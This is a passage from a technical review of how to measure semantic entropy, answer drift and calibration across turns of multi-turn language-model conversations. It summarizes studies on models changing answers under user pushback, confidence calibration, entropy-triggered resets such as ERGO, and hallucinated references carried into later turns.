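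*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the model's earlier answers in its context. The model judges a statement true or false, receives a challenge such as "Are you sure about that?", and answers again. This suits a study of pressure, but it changes the conversation being measured. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) queries the model less often, giving it the same query once before and once after an intervening task. This can show that the answer changed, but not at which turn.

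If the test question is multiple-choice, researchers can read the model's probability for each option directly instead of sampling answers. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does this at every turn. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so it repeats the question with the options rotated until each has occupied every position. Models that reason before answering still require sampling full responses.

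A forced choice can also produce answers that look very certain. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that when yes-or-no questions were put to a copy of a persuasion dialogue, 83.3% of the readings were close to one extreme or the other. An entropy series built from such readings would be near zero most of the time.

The larger drawback is that the answer to a test question may differ from what the assistant would have told the user. In the number version of the guessing game, GPT-4o changed its reported pick on 43% of turns, even at temperature zero, yet a judge model found no contradictions in its yes-or-no answers. (The paper defines the judge's score as the share of dialogues without contradictions, but its discussion treats it as the share with contradictions. This report follows the discussion.) The model may have had no settled pick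 until someone asked for one. A change in the test answers is therefore not enough to conclude that the assistant's advice has changed, which requires checking its replies to the user.

### Recorded history or live branches

With a recorded history, one samples replies at each turn of the transcript, measures their semantic entropy and then discards them. Five turns with ten samples each require 50 replies. The entropy values show where the conversation could have gone differently, but not what would have happened next, because every later turn still follows the assistant's original reply.

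Finding that out requires continuing the conversation from the sampled replies. If each of ten replies leads to ten more, a five-turn conversation needs 111,110 replies. Luo and colleagues kept their trees small by producing three continuations at each level and extending only one of them. Running the conversation ten times from the start needs only 50 replies for five turns, but it gives a single reply per history, so measuring the spread within each run takes extra samples.

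Live branches also need a source of user replies. A fixed script keeps the user's side constant, but a scripted reply such as "Yes, it's oil-based" makes no sense if the assistant never asked about the paint. A simulated user can adapt to the assistant, but it adds variation of its own.

A recorded history excludes any variation that arose at earlier turns, just as fixing the reasoning within a single reply excludes variation in that reasoning. *State-OPD* (2026) compares regenerating an agent's whole response with regenerating only the action that follows the original reasoning. A recorded history is the right choice for finding a fragile turn in a log, and reruns are better for finding out whether two users with the same problem would end up with different advice.

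### Mean, maximum or largest jump

Suppose one asks the same test question at five turns, takes ten samples each time, and finds that they split between two answers, A and B, as 10–0, 8–2, 5–5, 1–9 and 0–10. The entropies are 0, 0.50, 0.69, 0.33 and 0. Judged by entropy alone, the last turn looks as stable as the first, although the answer has changed from A to B.

The mean of this series is 0.30, the maximum is 0.69, and the largest rise from one turn to the next is 0.50. These values indicate instability, but they don't show that the answer changed, because a series that went from 10–0 to 5–5 and back to 10–0 could have similar values.

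The mean is useful for comparing how much chance affects two assistants over many conversations, but it hides instability at isolated turns. An even split at one turn out of twenty, with full agreement at the rest, gives a mean of only 0.03.

The maximum keeps the bad turn visible, but it tends to rise with the length of the conversation. Suppose the model gives one answer 90% of the time at every turn. At any given turn, a score computed from ten samples has a 7% chance of being 0.61 or higher. Over twenty turns, the chance that at least one score is that high is 77%. Maxima are therefore comparable only between conversations of the same length.

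Using the largest jump between turns removes any constant offset, such as that from a topic on which the model's replies always vary somewhat in meaning. *ERGO* uses jumps to trigger its alarm. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) also uses changes in uncertainty rather than its level, to predict, as the words arrive, where a speaker might finish. But a jump combines the sampling errors of two turns. If all ten sampled replies agree in one turn and one differs from the other nine in the next, the jump is 0.33. A slow rise may also never produce a large jump.

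*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that took up to 80 steps to research a question on the web. It compared six ways to summarize a series of per-step values: the mean, the running maximum, the running minimum, the last value, and the averages of the last three and last five. The last value of the agent's stated confidence predicted failure best, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the task, stated confidence had an AUROC of only about 0.60, or 0.62 with the running minimum. The researchers' explanation is that agents often dropped one line of search for another, so doubts about the abandoned line had little bearing on the final answer.

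That study left semantic entropy out of the halfway comparison because it computed entropy from the final answers of eight complete runs. Asking a fixed test question midway would supply answers to compare, though the researchers didn't try this. A conversation that changes topic may have the same problem as an agent that changes its search. If so, a summary of the turns since the last change of topic would be more useful than one of the whole conversation.

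### Measuring the change between turns

If the model goes straight from 10–0 to 0–10, as Mara's assistant did when she questioned its advice, the entropy series contains only zeros, so no summary of it can show that the model reversed its answer.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can. It compares two distributions over the same set of meanings. If p and q are the distributions at two turns and m is their average, then

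JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

where H is ordinary entropy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69, when they have no meaning in common. For the first and last turns of the example, both entropies are zero and the average distribution is an even split, so the divergence is 0.69.

| Turn | Split between A and B | Semantic entropy | Divergence from previous turn | Divergence from first turn |
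|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 8–2 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 5–5 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0–10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The steps are all small and add up to only 0.26, much less than the total change of 0.69, so someone who compares only neighbouring turns could miss a gradual reversal. Someone who compares only the first and last turns would miss an answer that goes from A to B and back to A. *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) makes the same argument about a model's internal layers, where the total change from first to last hides the revisions along the way. For a conversation, it is best to compute both columns.

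Luo and colleagues used a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two turns' probabilities. It becomes infinite if a meaning appears that had probability zero at the earlier turn, which happens constantly with sampled answers. In the example, it becomes infinite when B appears at the second turn.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for this reason, and because its value is the same whichever distribution comes first. The paper applies it within a single chain of mathematical reasoning or code. At each candidate break in the text, the researchers prompted the model for its final answer and compared the answer distributions before and after the step. They then tested which signals best located the steps that changed the model's chance of success. Measures of answer change ranked first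 in all eight pairings of model and benchmark, ahead of a token-based uncertainty score. This result supports tracking changes in the answer as well as uncertainty, but the study didn't test semantic entropy or dialogue.

In a conversation, the judge has to cluster the answers from all turns together, so that "sand it" gets the same label at turn 1 and turn 5. The question also has to stay the same. If one turn is about sanding and the next is about brushes, the replies share no meanings, and the divergence is 0.69 whether or not the assistant has changed its mind.

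Some divergence also arises by chance. One check is to pool the twenty answers from two turns, split them at random into two groups of ten, and count how often the groups differ at least as much as the turns did. For the step from 5–5 to 1–9, the largest in the table, this happens in 14% of splits. For the first and last turns, it happens in about one in 92,000.

A control with no earlier turns helps separate drift from ordinary variation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compares one conversation, in which a question is followed by four neutral requests to elaborate, with five new conversations that each ask only that question. Variation beyond that found across the five separate conversations counts as drift. The study used only fifteen questions per model for the longer conversations, so its design is more useful than its estimates.

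### From one conversation to many reruns

The same mathematics connects semantic entropy to run-to-run divergence. Suppose one reruns a conversation many times and puts the test question at the same turn in each run. Let X be the history a run has reached by then, and A the meaning of its answer. The probability of an answer in the pool of all runs is its average probability over the histories:

p(a) = Σ p(x) p(a | x), over every history x

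The mutual information between X and A measures how much knowing the history helps to predict the answer:

I(X; A) = Σ p(x) Σ p(a | x) ln [p(a | x) / p(a)]

Splitting the logarithm into ln p(a | x) and −ln p(a) gives two sums. The first is minus the average entropy within each history, and the second is the entropy of the pool. Rearranging the terms gives

H(A) = Σ p(x) H(A | x) + I(X; A)

The entropy of the pooled answers equals the average semantic entropy within each history plus the mutual information between history and answer. This is standard information theory applied to reruns of a conversation. The earlier split of an ambiguous question into its possible readings has the same form, with readings in place of histories. Aichberger and colleagues use a similar split across models, where total uncertainty is one model's semantic entropy plus its average divergence from other plausible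 models.

Suppose half the reruns settle on A and half on B. Every answer sampled from a given run agrees, so each run scores zero, but the pool scores 0.69. All of that is mutual information. The pool alone can't reveal this, because quite different situations produce the same total:

| Situation | Average entropy within a history | Mutual information | Entropy of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run splits 5–5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
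| Half the runs split 9–1, half 1–9 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Half the runs split 10–0, half 0–10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first situation, ten samples from any one conversation are enough to reveal the problem. In the last, sampling from one conversation will not reveal it, however many samples are taken, because the difference arose at an earlier turn. A majority vote among the sampled replies would not help either.

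When two histories are equally common, the mutual information between history and answer equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two answer distributions. The same calculation therefore measures both between-turn change, by comparing two turns of one conversation, and run-to-run divergence, by comparing the same turn in two conversations.

The pooled entropy is itself a semantic entropy if we treat the whole conversation as one long reply to the opening message and compare only the outcomes. Li and colleagues used discrete semantic entropy this way for their research agents. They computed it over the final answers of eight runs, and it detected failures with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84 in the six settings where they reported it. This score combines both terms of the formula, so it can't distinguish an agent that is undecided at the end from one that reaches firm conclusions that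 differ between runs.

Separating the terms requires several answers from each of several conversation histories. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 sometimes answers the same question differently in different conversations, which is the kind of dependence that mutual information measures. But with only one answer from each conversation, a mismatch could also occur because the model's answers vary within each conversation, unless decoding is greedy.

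With ten reruns and ten answers from each, the estimated mutual information tends to be too high, because small samples lower the average estimated entropy within a history more than that of the pooled answers. If every history has the same even split of answers, the true mutual information is zero, but the estimate is still about 0.05. Shuffling the answers among the histories shows how much mutual information to expect by chance. Ten reruns can also miss a rare outcome, just as ten samples can miss a minority answer.

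One can also divide the mutual information among the turns. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) uses the chain rule for mutual information to separate the contribution of the user's messages from that of the assistant's replies. The paper applies the rule to the information needed to resolve the user's request, but it also applies to the answer in a set of reruns. Each message's share is the information it adds about the final answer beyond the messages before it. If the user follows a fixed script, the user's share is zero and all the divergence comes from the assistant. Estimating each turn's share would take many branches, so it is probably practical only for short conversations.

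### When a falling series is healthy

Entropy often falls during a conversation because the user has supplied useful information. Suppose Mara asks which undercoat to use, and ten sampled answers split evenly between two products because she hasn't said whether the old paint is oil-based. Once she says that it is, all ten answers recommend the same product, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to zero, as it should.

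The mutual-information formula also gives the expected size of such a fall. If O is the user's possible response to a question, the expected information gain is

H(A) − Σ p(o) H(A | o) = I(A; O)

In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal*, Ling and colleagues' product-finding system uses this quantity to choose its next question. If Mara is equally likely to say yes or no, and either answer would settle the choice of undercoat, the expected gain is 0.69. Asking for her favourite colour would have an expected gain of zero.

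Mutual information can't be negative, so new information never raises a perfectly consistent reasoner's entropy on average, though a single surprising fact can. If nine answers in ten recommend sanding and Mara then mentions that the old paint may contain lead, a 5–5 split might be the better response, in which case the rise in entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 is a good sign.

Entropy can also stay above zero in a healthy series. Samanta and colleagues showed models a sequence of coin flips and asked for the chance of heads on the next one. After t flips with h heads, the correct estimate is (h + 1)/(t + 2), assuming every bias is equally likely at the start. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the entropy of the next flip should settle near 0.56 nats. The larger models often predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which would make the entropy fall too far. The study tested Llama 3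 and Qwen 2.5 models with at most 70 billion parameters, so newer models may do better.

Some measures of uncertainty fall for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when models talk to each other, the entropy of the words in each reply declines steadily, but the similarity of meaning between turns doesn't rise. The models repeat more words without necessarily repeating what they mean. In the score of He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, the estimate of uncertainty can never rise, and each relevant sentence reduces it, even one that contradicts an earlier sentence. They state that the score doesn't measure factual correctness.

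### When a falling series means the model is stuck

The series looks the same if the model sticks to an early mistake. Suppose the assistant assumes at turn 1 that Mara's old paint is water-based and builds a plan on that assumption. Mara then mentions that the paint is oil-based, but at turn 4 all ten answers still recommend the wrong undercoat. The entropy has fallen to zero because the model keeps relying on its own earlier replies.

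*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) shows that entropy and accuracy can be only loosely connected. In one condition, a model requested medical evidence step by step. In the other, it saw the complete case without the diagnosis, ranked the most useful facts, and then received them in that order for a fresh attempt at diagnosis. Over the first three steps with ranked facts, entropy fell by 0.439 bits (0.30 nats) and the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by 0.298. When the model chose its own questions, that probability rose by only 0.084 and entropy did not clearly change.

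The answer distributions moved by similar amounts with and without ranked facts (Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.633 and 0.531), but the correct diagnosis gained more than three times as much probability with the ranked facts. Some large changes went in the wrong direction. Similarly, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that many second-turn answers given with more confidence than the first had changed from right to wrong.

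One way to test for a stuck model is to put the user's information into a single new prompt, without the assistant's earlier replies, and ask the test question there. If all ten answers to the new prompt recommend the undercoat for oil-based paint, while all ten in the conversation recommend the other, the divergence between them is 0.69, and the earlier replies are the likely cause. If the two sets of answers agree, the user's information is enough to explain the model's position. Samanta and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the coin flips, giving the same sequence either in one prompt or one flip at a time. The smallest models made visibly different predictions in the two formats, and the difference shrank as the models grew.

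Agreement with the new prompt doesn't prove that the answer is right. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied 81 wrong answers to trivia questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had repeated when asked again. Further repetition corrected two of them and a new chat corrected none, so the conversation wasn't keeping the model wrong. The errors seem to have been consistent from the start. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. In a related test on several models, a retrieved sentence fixed 67% to 76% of such errors if it contained the answer and at most 12% if it didn't (16% under a second scoring method).

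Tran tracked four measures of confidence, though not semantic entropy, and they disagreed with each other on the same turns. For Qwen, a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave higher scores both when a wrong answer persisted and when the model switched to the right answer. Results from Llama 3 gave some support for this pattern, but results from the other four models did not.

*TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a study of models under repeated pressure from users, found wrong answers less persistent. It reports that initially wrong answers changed up to 50% of the time by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% for initially right ones. This is compatible with Tran's result, because Tran selected errors that had already survived one repetition, and a changed answer may still be wrong. A series that stays at zero after a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct. Adding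 a relevant fact that should change the answer and checking whether the distribution moves is a more informative test.

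## What studies of multi-turn conversations have found

The most direct test of semantic entropy in dialogue would compute it at every turn of many conversations, then check whether high values precede wrong answers, reversals or failed tasks. Searches of arXiv up to October 2026 found no study that does this, though one may exist elsewhere. Researchers have tracked other signals of uncertainty across conversations, and a few have applied semantic entropy or a similar measure to related problems.

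### Does spread predict a change of answer?

He and colleagues suspected that answers flip mostly where the model is uncertain. If so, Mara's assistant would be more likely to reverse itself when she objects if it is divided about sanding. *Who Flips?* (2026) gives this some support. When models were given a counterargument to their first answer, those that had hedged more in that answer, or had written a longer one, were more likely to give it up. But hedging in one reply is only indirect evidence of how much a model's answers vary when the question is repeated, because a model can put "I think" in front of the same answer ten times or give ten different answers without hedging.

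*DYNAMICQA* (2024) measured semantic entropy itself and found it a poor guide to whether a model would use a passage of text added to a question. The study scored how far the passage moved the model's answer. The strongest correlation with that score was how changeable the fact is over time, and at −0.27 it accounts for only about 7% of the variation. This was a single-turn test, so the model had no earlier answer of its own to defend. But Mara's objection also works by adding text to the history, so the result is a reason not to assume that divided advice is easily overturned.

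*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) is closest in design to the missing test. The researchers used logistic regression to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to resist some persuasion and accept some, would switch its answer when a second model proposed a different one. One of the five inputs was the entropy of twenty sampled answers sorted into bins, which for short answers amounts to discrete semantic entropy. The others were the model's probabilities for the two competing answers and how confident each side sounded. Those probabilities carry some of the same information as the entropy, so a study of semantic entropy would have to fit the regression with and without the entropy to see what it adds.

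### Confidence as hints accumulate

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested whether a model's confidence rises as it gets more information during a conversation. They created two guessing games with a method they call Hinter–Guesser. One model has the secret answer, an object or a city, and gives a helpful but not obvious hint at each turn. A second model gives its best guess and indicates whether other answers would still fit. The game ends when the guess is right and the second model indicates that no other answer fits.

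The researchers kept only the games that ended this way, which left 226 objects and 223 cities. They also used two sets of quiz questions whose clues become more specific. They gave four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen 2.5, the transcripts and asked for a guess at every turn. Because the transcripts were fixed, any variation among the sampled guesses was within-turn spread.

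One of the five confidence measures, self-consistency, is closely related to semantic entropy, which was not included. Self-consistency is the share of sampled answers that match the answer the model gave. If six of ten samples match, self-consistency is 0.6. The semantic entropy is 0.67 if the other four have the same meaning as each other and 1.23 if they all differ. Unlike semantic entropy, self-consistency also depends on which answer the model gave. The two measures agree when nearly all the samples have the same meaning, with self-consistency close to one and semantic entropy close to zero.

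Zhang and colleagues wanted confidence to match accuracy at every stage of a conversation. Their calibration error, InfoECE, groups turns by how far through the conversation they come, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages these differences. They also wanted confidence to rise from turn to turn, which they measured with Kendall's τ. It is 1 if confidence always rises and 0 if there is no overall trend. The results for the city game were:

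| Model | Right guesses | Self-consistency: calibration error (points) | Self-consistency: τ | P(Sufficient): calibration error (points) | P(Sufficient): τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 38 | 0.09 | 35 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 57 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 51 | 0.36 | 27 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 16% | 69 | 0.13 | 28 | 0.84 |

The larger Qwen model guessed correctly 16% of the time, with an error of 69 points, so its guesses must have agreed with each other about 85% of the time. Semantic entropy would therefore have been low for many of the wrong guesses. Early in the game, dozens of cities may fit the hints, but semantic entropy is zero if the model names the same city every time.

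Zhang and colleagues introduced P(Sufficient), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether the information so far is enough to show that its answer is the only correct one. P(Sufficient) did better than self-consistency on both measures in the city game. On the quiz questions, where only one answer is ever correct, self-consistency was usually the best calibrated.

The τ values for self-consistency are low partly because the formula divides by the number of all pairs of turns, including pairs with equal confidence, which count as neither rises nor falls. If self-consistency over five turns is 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it never falls, but τ is only 0.4. Self-consistency is a share of twenty samples, so it produces many more ties than a probability with several decimal places. Semantic entropy from ten samples would have the same problem.

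Zhang and colleagues also checked whether confidence rises just because the conversation gets longer. They replaced a real hint with a useless exchange ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes."). In the city game, a real hint raised self-consistency by 9.8 points on average over the four models, and the useless exchange lowered it by 1.8. In the object game, the changes were 1.7 and 0.8 points, so self-consistency barely distinguished a real hint from a useless exchange. The object game allows only yes-or-no questions, and one more "yes" may give the model little information.

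In their last comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a summary of the hints, and the models' accuracy differed by less than one point on average. This seems to conflict with Laban and colleagues, who found that models do much worse when instructions arrive over several turns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their tasks were easier to combine because they involved no complicated arithmetic. The fixed transcripts probably matter as well, because they contain the hints but none of the tested model's own wrong guesses, so an early mistake couldn't influence a later answer. If that is the explanation, a test of semantic entropy has to let the assistant build on its own replies, or it will leave out one of the main reasons models do worse over several turns.

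### Confidence under pressure

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, the user pressures the model without adding information. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered questions on trivia, science and topics people had searched for on Google. The researchers replied with messages picked at random from eight types, including mild doubt, insults and suggestions of a different answer. They stopped when the model changed its answer or the conversation reached five turns.

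The measure ECE@T groups the answers at turn T by similar confidence, then averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. If every answer were given with 90% confidence and 60% were right, the error would be 30 points.

With confidence measured by sequence likelihood, the length-normalised probability of the answer, the error for Llama on trivia rose from 6.4 points at the first turn to 26.4 at the second. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where Llama's confidence rose, its answer had changed from right to wrong.

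This study also included self-consistency but not semantic entropy. Averaged over the three models and three question sets, the error for sequence likelihood rose from 17.3 to 28.1 points, and the error for self-consistency from 25.6 to 29.3. The error for self-consistency rose less, but it started higher and ended at about the same level.

The researchers' remedy, MTCal, is a small neural network that uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that its answer is right. They trained it to predict the accuracy of similar answers at the same turn. After one challenge, its error was between 2.3 and 9.2 points in all nine combinations. This is a large improvement, but MTCal requires access to the model's internals and labelled training answers, and it gives only one estimate per reply, even if the reply makes several claims.

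ConfChat uses this estimate to choose the model's words. At each step it takes the five most likely tokens and scores each by a weighted average of its probability (40%) and MTCal's confidence (60%). From the second turn on, it also adds the candidates' first-turn scores, which favors words from the original answer. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the model was challenged. But the researchers didn't design the challenges to supply correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether ConfChat would also keep a wrong answer after a valid correction.

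Semantic entropy isn't a probability that an answer is right, so it must be converted into one using labelled answers before calibration error can be computed. AUROC doesn't require this conversion. Tran computed AUROC for four measures of confidence in Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after a user disputed the model's answers to 195 trivia questions and proposed a wrong answer each time.

| Measure | AUROC before the challenge | AUROC after the challenge |
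|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on the internal state | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Three measures that were equally good at the first turn had very different values at the second. A result from single questions therefore doesn't carry over to a later turn, even for the same model and the same questions.

Tran expects semantic entropy to behave like sequence likelihood, because both derive from the model's next-token probabilities. If so, it would become much less useful when the user starts to argue. The calibration results are some reason to doubt Tran's prediction, since self-consistency derives from the same probabilities and changed much less than likelihood did. But calibration and ranking are different properties, so testing it requires sampling replies after the challenge and computing the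 AUROC.

### What the user says matters

Tran also varied the user's second message while keeping the first answer fixed. Of 200 trivia questions, Qwen had answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| User's second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Says the answer is correct | 8 | 2 |
| Says it is wrong, without an alternative | 71 | 12 |
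| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

An objection without an alternative answer turned 60% of the right answers wrong and corrected 15% of the wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Across several kinds of pushback, they changed 43.1% and 41.8% of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 14.0% and 12.5% of their wrong answers. The most effective kind of pushback differed between the two models. Current assistants may well resist pushback better than these small models.

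Tran interprets the effect of a bare objection as added randomness, because the answers changed in both directions. If so, ten replies sampled after "I think that's wrong" should give several different answers, and semantic entropy should rise. After the user names a wrong answer, most replies should repeat that answer, and semantic entropy should stay low. Neither prediction has been tested, because Tran used greedy decoding, which gives one reply per history. A model could also respond to a bare objection by switching to the same second choice every time, which would keep semantic entropy low.

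If the prediction holds, semantic entropy would detect the confusion that a vague objection causes, but not a reversal in which the user supplies the wrong answer. In Tran's experiment, supplying the wrong answer led to the loss of slightly more right answers than a vague objection did. Comparing the distributions of answers before and after the user's message would detect both.

Another way to measure instability under pressure is to count the turns until a model first reverses its answer. *TRUTH DECAY* does this for switches from a right answer to a wrong one and calls the measure "resilience to switching." Leaving out conversations with no reversal makes a model look less stable than it is. If a model has a 10% chance of switching at each turn, its first switch comes at turn ten on average. In five-turn conversations, however, 59% would end without a switch, and the rest would switch at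 turn 2.8 on average, far too early to represent the model's stability. Survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, correctly accounts for the conversations that end without a switch. It would also suit a study of semantic entropy, because it can estimate how much high entropy at one turn raises the chance of a reversal at the next.

### Entropy as a trigger

The work of Laban and colleagues on instructions revealed piece by piece also led to a practical system. They found that average performance was 39% lower than when the model received everything at once, and that unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores, was 112% higher. The designers of *ERGO* tried to recover this loss by watching for jumps in uncertainty. If the average token entropy of a reply exceeds the previous turn's by more than a set threshold, three things happen:

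1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
2. A new instance of the model answers this prompt without seeing the earlier conversation.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

Token entropy and semantic entropy can rank replies in opposite orders. Suppose the advice in a 200-token reply to Mara depends on one word, "sand" or "prime", each with probability 0.5, and every other token is certain. The semantic entropy is 0.69, but the average token entropy is only 0.003. Now suppose the model is certain to recommend sanding, but the reply has twenty points where two phrasings are equally likely. The semantic entropy is zero, but the average token entropy is 0.07, twenty times higher than in the first case. ERGO uses token entropy because it needs no extra samples and no second model. It presents token entropy as a low-compute substitute for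 measures based on meaning, but does not compare the two.

The ERGO experiments covered five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, and five tasks: writing code, database queries, calls to software tools, captions for tables, and arithmetic. The average score over the 25 combinations of model and task was 69 out of 100 with the full instructions in one message, 43 with the instructions in pieces, and 67 with ERGO. The reported 56.6% gain is an average of relative gains, so it gives great weight to cases with low starting scores. Llama's coding score, for example, rose from 21.7 to 52.0, a gain of 140%. Measured in points, ERGO still recovered most of the loss.

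It is less clear how much of this is due to the entropy trigger, because the reset alone should help by putting the task into one prompt and removing the assistant's earlier mistakes. The ERGO paper compares the method with resets at random times and resets after every fifth message, using Llama and 50 questions per task. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points and the fixed schedule gained 26, but ERGO also used 96 resets, compared with 44 for the fixed schedule. On tool calls, ERGO used fewer resets than either alternative and gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the fixed schedule and 4.5 for random timing. This is better evidence that the timing matters, though a difference of four points is small for 50 questions.

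The reported 35.3% fall in unreliability is harder to interpret. ERGO ran each task three times but took its baseline figures from Laban and colleagues, who ran each task ten times. The gap between percentiles, which measures unreliability, tends to be smaller with fewer runs. For a model that solves a task in half its attempts, with the usual interpolation between scores, the average gap is 98 points with ten runs and 60 with three, a fall of 39% with no change in the model. If the baseline for unreliability comes from the ten-run figures, as the paper's description suggests, much of the improvement could be due to the smaller number of runs. The number of runs does not bias the gain in average score, so that result is more secure.

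*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes HASSUM, a system in which a lead agent uses semantic uncertainty to decide when other agents' work needs a recovery step. This trigger fired relatively rarely, but the designers argue that it caught the more consequential failures when it did. Its value depended on whether the lead agent then tried something different, and on whether the task's typical failures involved unstable meanings. HASSUM coordinates agents and does not chat with a user, but the second condition also applies to dialogue. If an assistant's main fault is making false assumptions confidently, a trigger based on unstable meanings won't help.

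### Spread of meaning within an utterance

The recent dialogue study *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* predicts where a speaker might finish, and compares token entropy with a measure based on meaning. A model generated 25 continuations after each part of an utterance, and the researchers measured the spread of the continuations' embeddings with SNNE, the nearest-neighbour score of Nguyen and colleagues.

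The semantic measure's predictions averaged 0.545 on F0.5, a score that combines precision (how many of the predicted points were right) and recall (how many of the right points the method found), with more weight on precision. Next-token entropy averaged 0.319, and a measure of how improbable the tokens were in the same 25 continuations averaged 0.328. The semantic measure's advantage didn't depend on a lucky choice of settings, since its worst score, 0.385, was higher than the best token-based score, 0.376.

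Because the second token-based measure used the same continuations, the advantage must come from comparing their content. This supports the idea that meaning carries information about a conversation that token probabilities don't capture. The result doesn't show that semantic entropy would improve on ERGO's trigger, because predicting the end of a turn is very different from predicting a mistake. In the middle of a sentence, many continuations can be possible without anything being wrong.

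### Repetition and copied mistakes

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that word variety falls when models talk to each other, but *TRUTH DECAY* reports that the entropy of the wording increased in multi-step conversations. The settings probably explain the difference. The models in *TRUTH DECAY* were challenged and had to justify themselves, and the paper found that replies containing a rationale had higher entropy.

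Both studies measured the words within each reply. Semantic entropy measures the disagreement among several replies to the same history, so we can learn little about it from either result. For example, Mara's assistant could use "door", "sand" and "primer" in every message and still recommend different things across several replies to the same history.

In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, models hallucinated more in later turns on tasks that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. The researchers argue that the models condition on their own earlier mistakes, since the input at each turn includes the full conversation. In coding tasks, however, the hallucination rate fell over the turns.

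If a model copies an invented reference from its own earlier reply, semantic entropy could fall as the model repeats the error. When a user first asks for a source on lead paint, ten sampled replies might name ten different reports, and the high entropy would correctly signal that the source is unreliable. Once one of those reports is in the conversation history, all ten samples may name it when the user asks again, and the entropy would be zero. It is therefore best to measure a claim's entropy when the claim first appears.

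References can also change between turns when nothing new has come up. To tell this apart from copying, one would extract the references at each turn and record which persist, which disappear and which are real, since a stable list may still contain references that don't exist.

An assistant can also get stuck in a loop. If it asks Mara what paint is on the door, receives an answer and asks again, all ten samples may contain the same question, which would make the semantic entropy zero. *TRACER* (2026), a risk score for assistants that use tools in dialogue, combines the improbability of the model's words with separate measures of repetition and of mismatches between what a tool returned and what the assistant then said. Semantic entropy could replace the first measure but not the other two.

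### Longer tasks and final outcomes

Studies of agents track uncertainty over many more steps than a typical chat has, and some of them involve conversation. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a pilot on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with a second model playing the customer. The researchers recorded token log-probability, token entropy and stated confidence, and averaged each over the whole conversation. They ran each task only once, at a temperature of zero, so the results don't show how much the replies could have varied.

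Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain why good estimates for single steps don't guarantee a good estimate for the whole task. Suppose each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, and the task succeeds only if all ten are. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds 35% of the time. If the errors all occur in the same 10% of runs, it succeeds 90% of the time. The estimate for each step is correct either way. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs depend on one another, so multiplying or averaging step values can mislead. For the same reason, accurate semantic entropy values for Mara's turns wouldn't give the chance that her door ends up properly painted.

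In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. Any test of semantic entropy in conversation should include the same baseline, because errors and entropy may both change with the turn number without being otherwise related.

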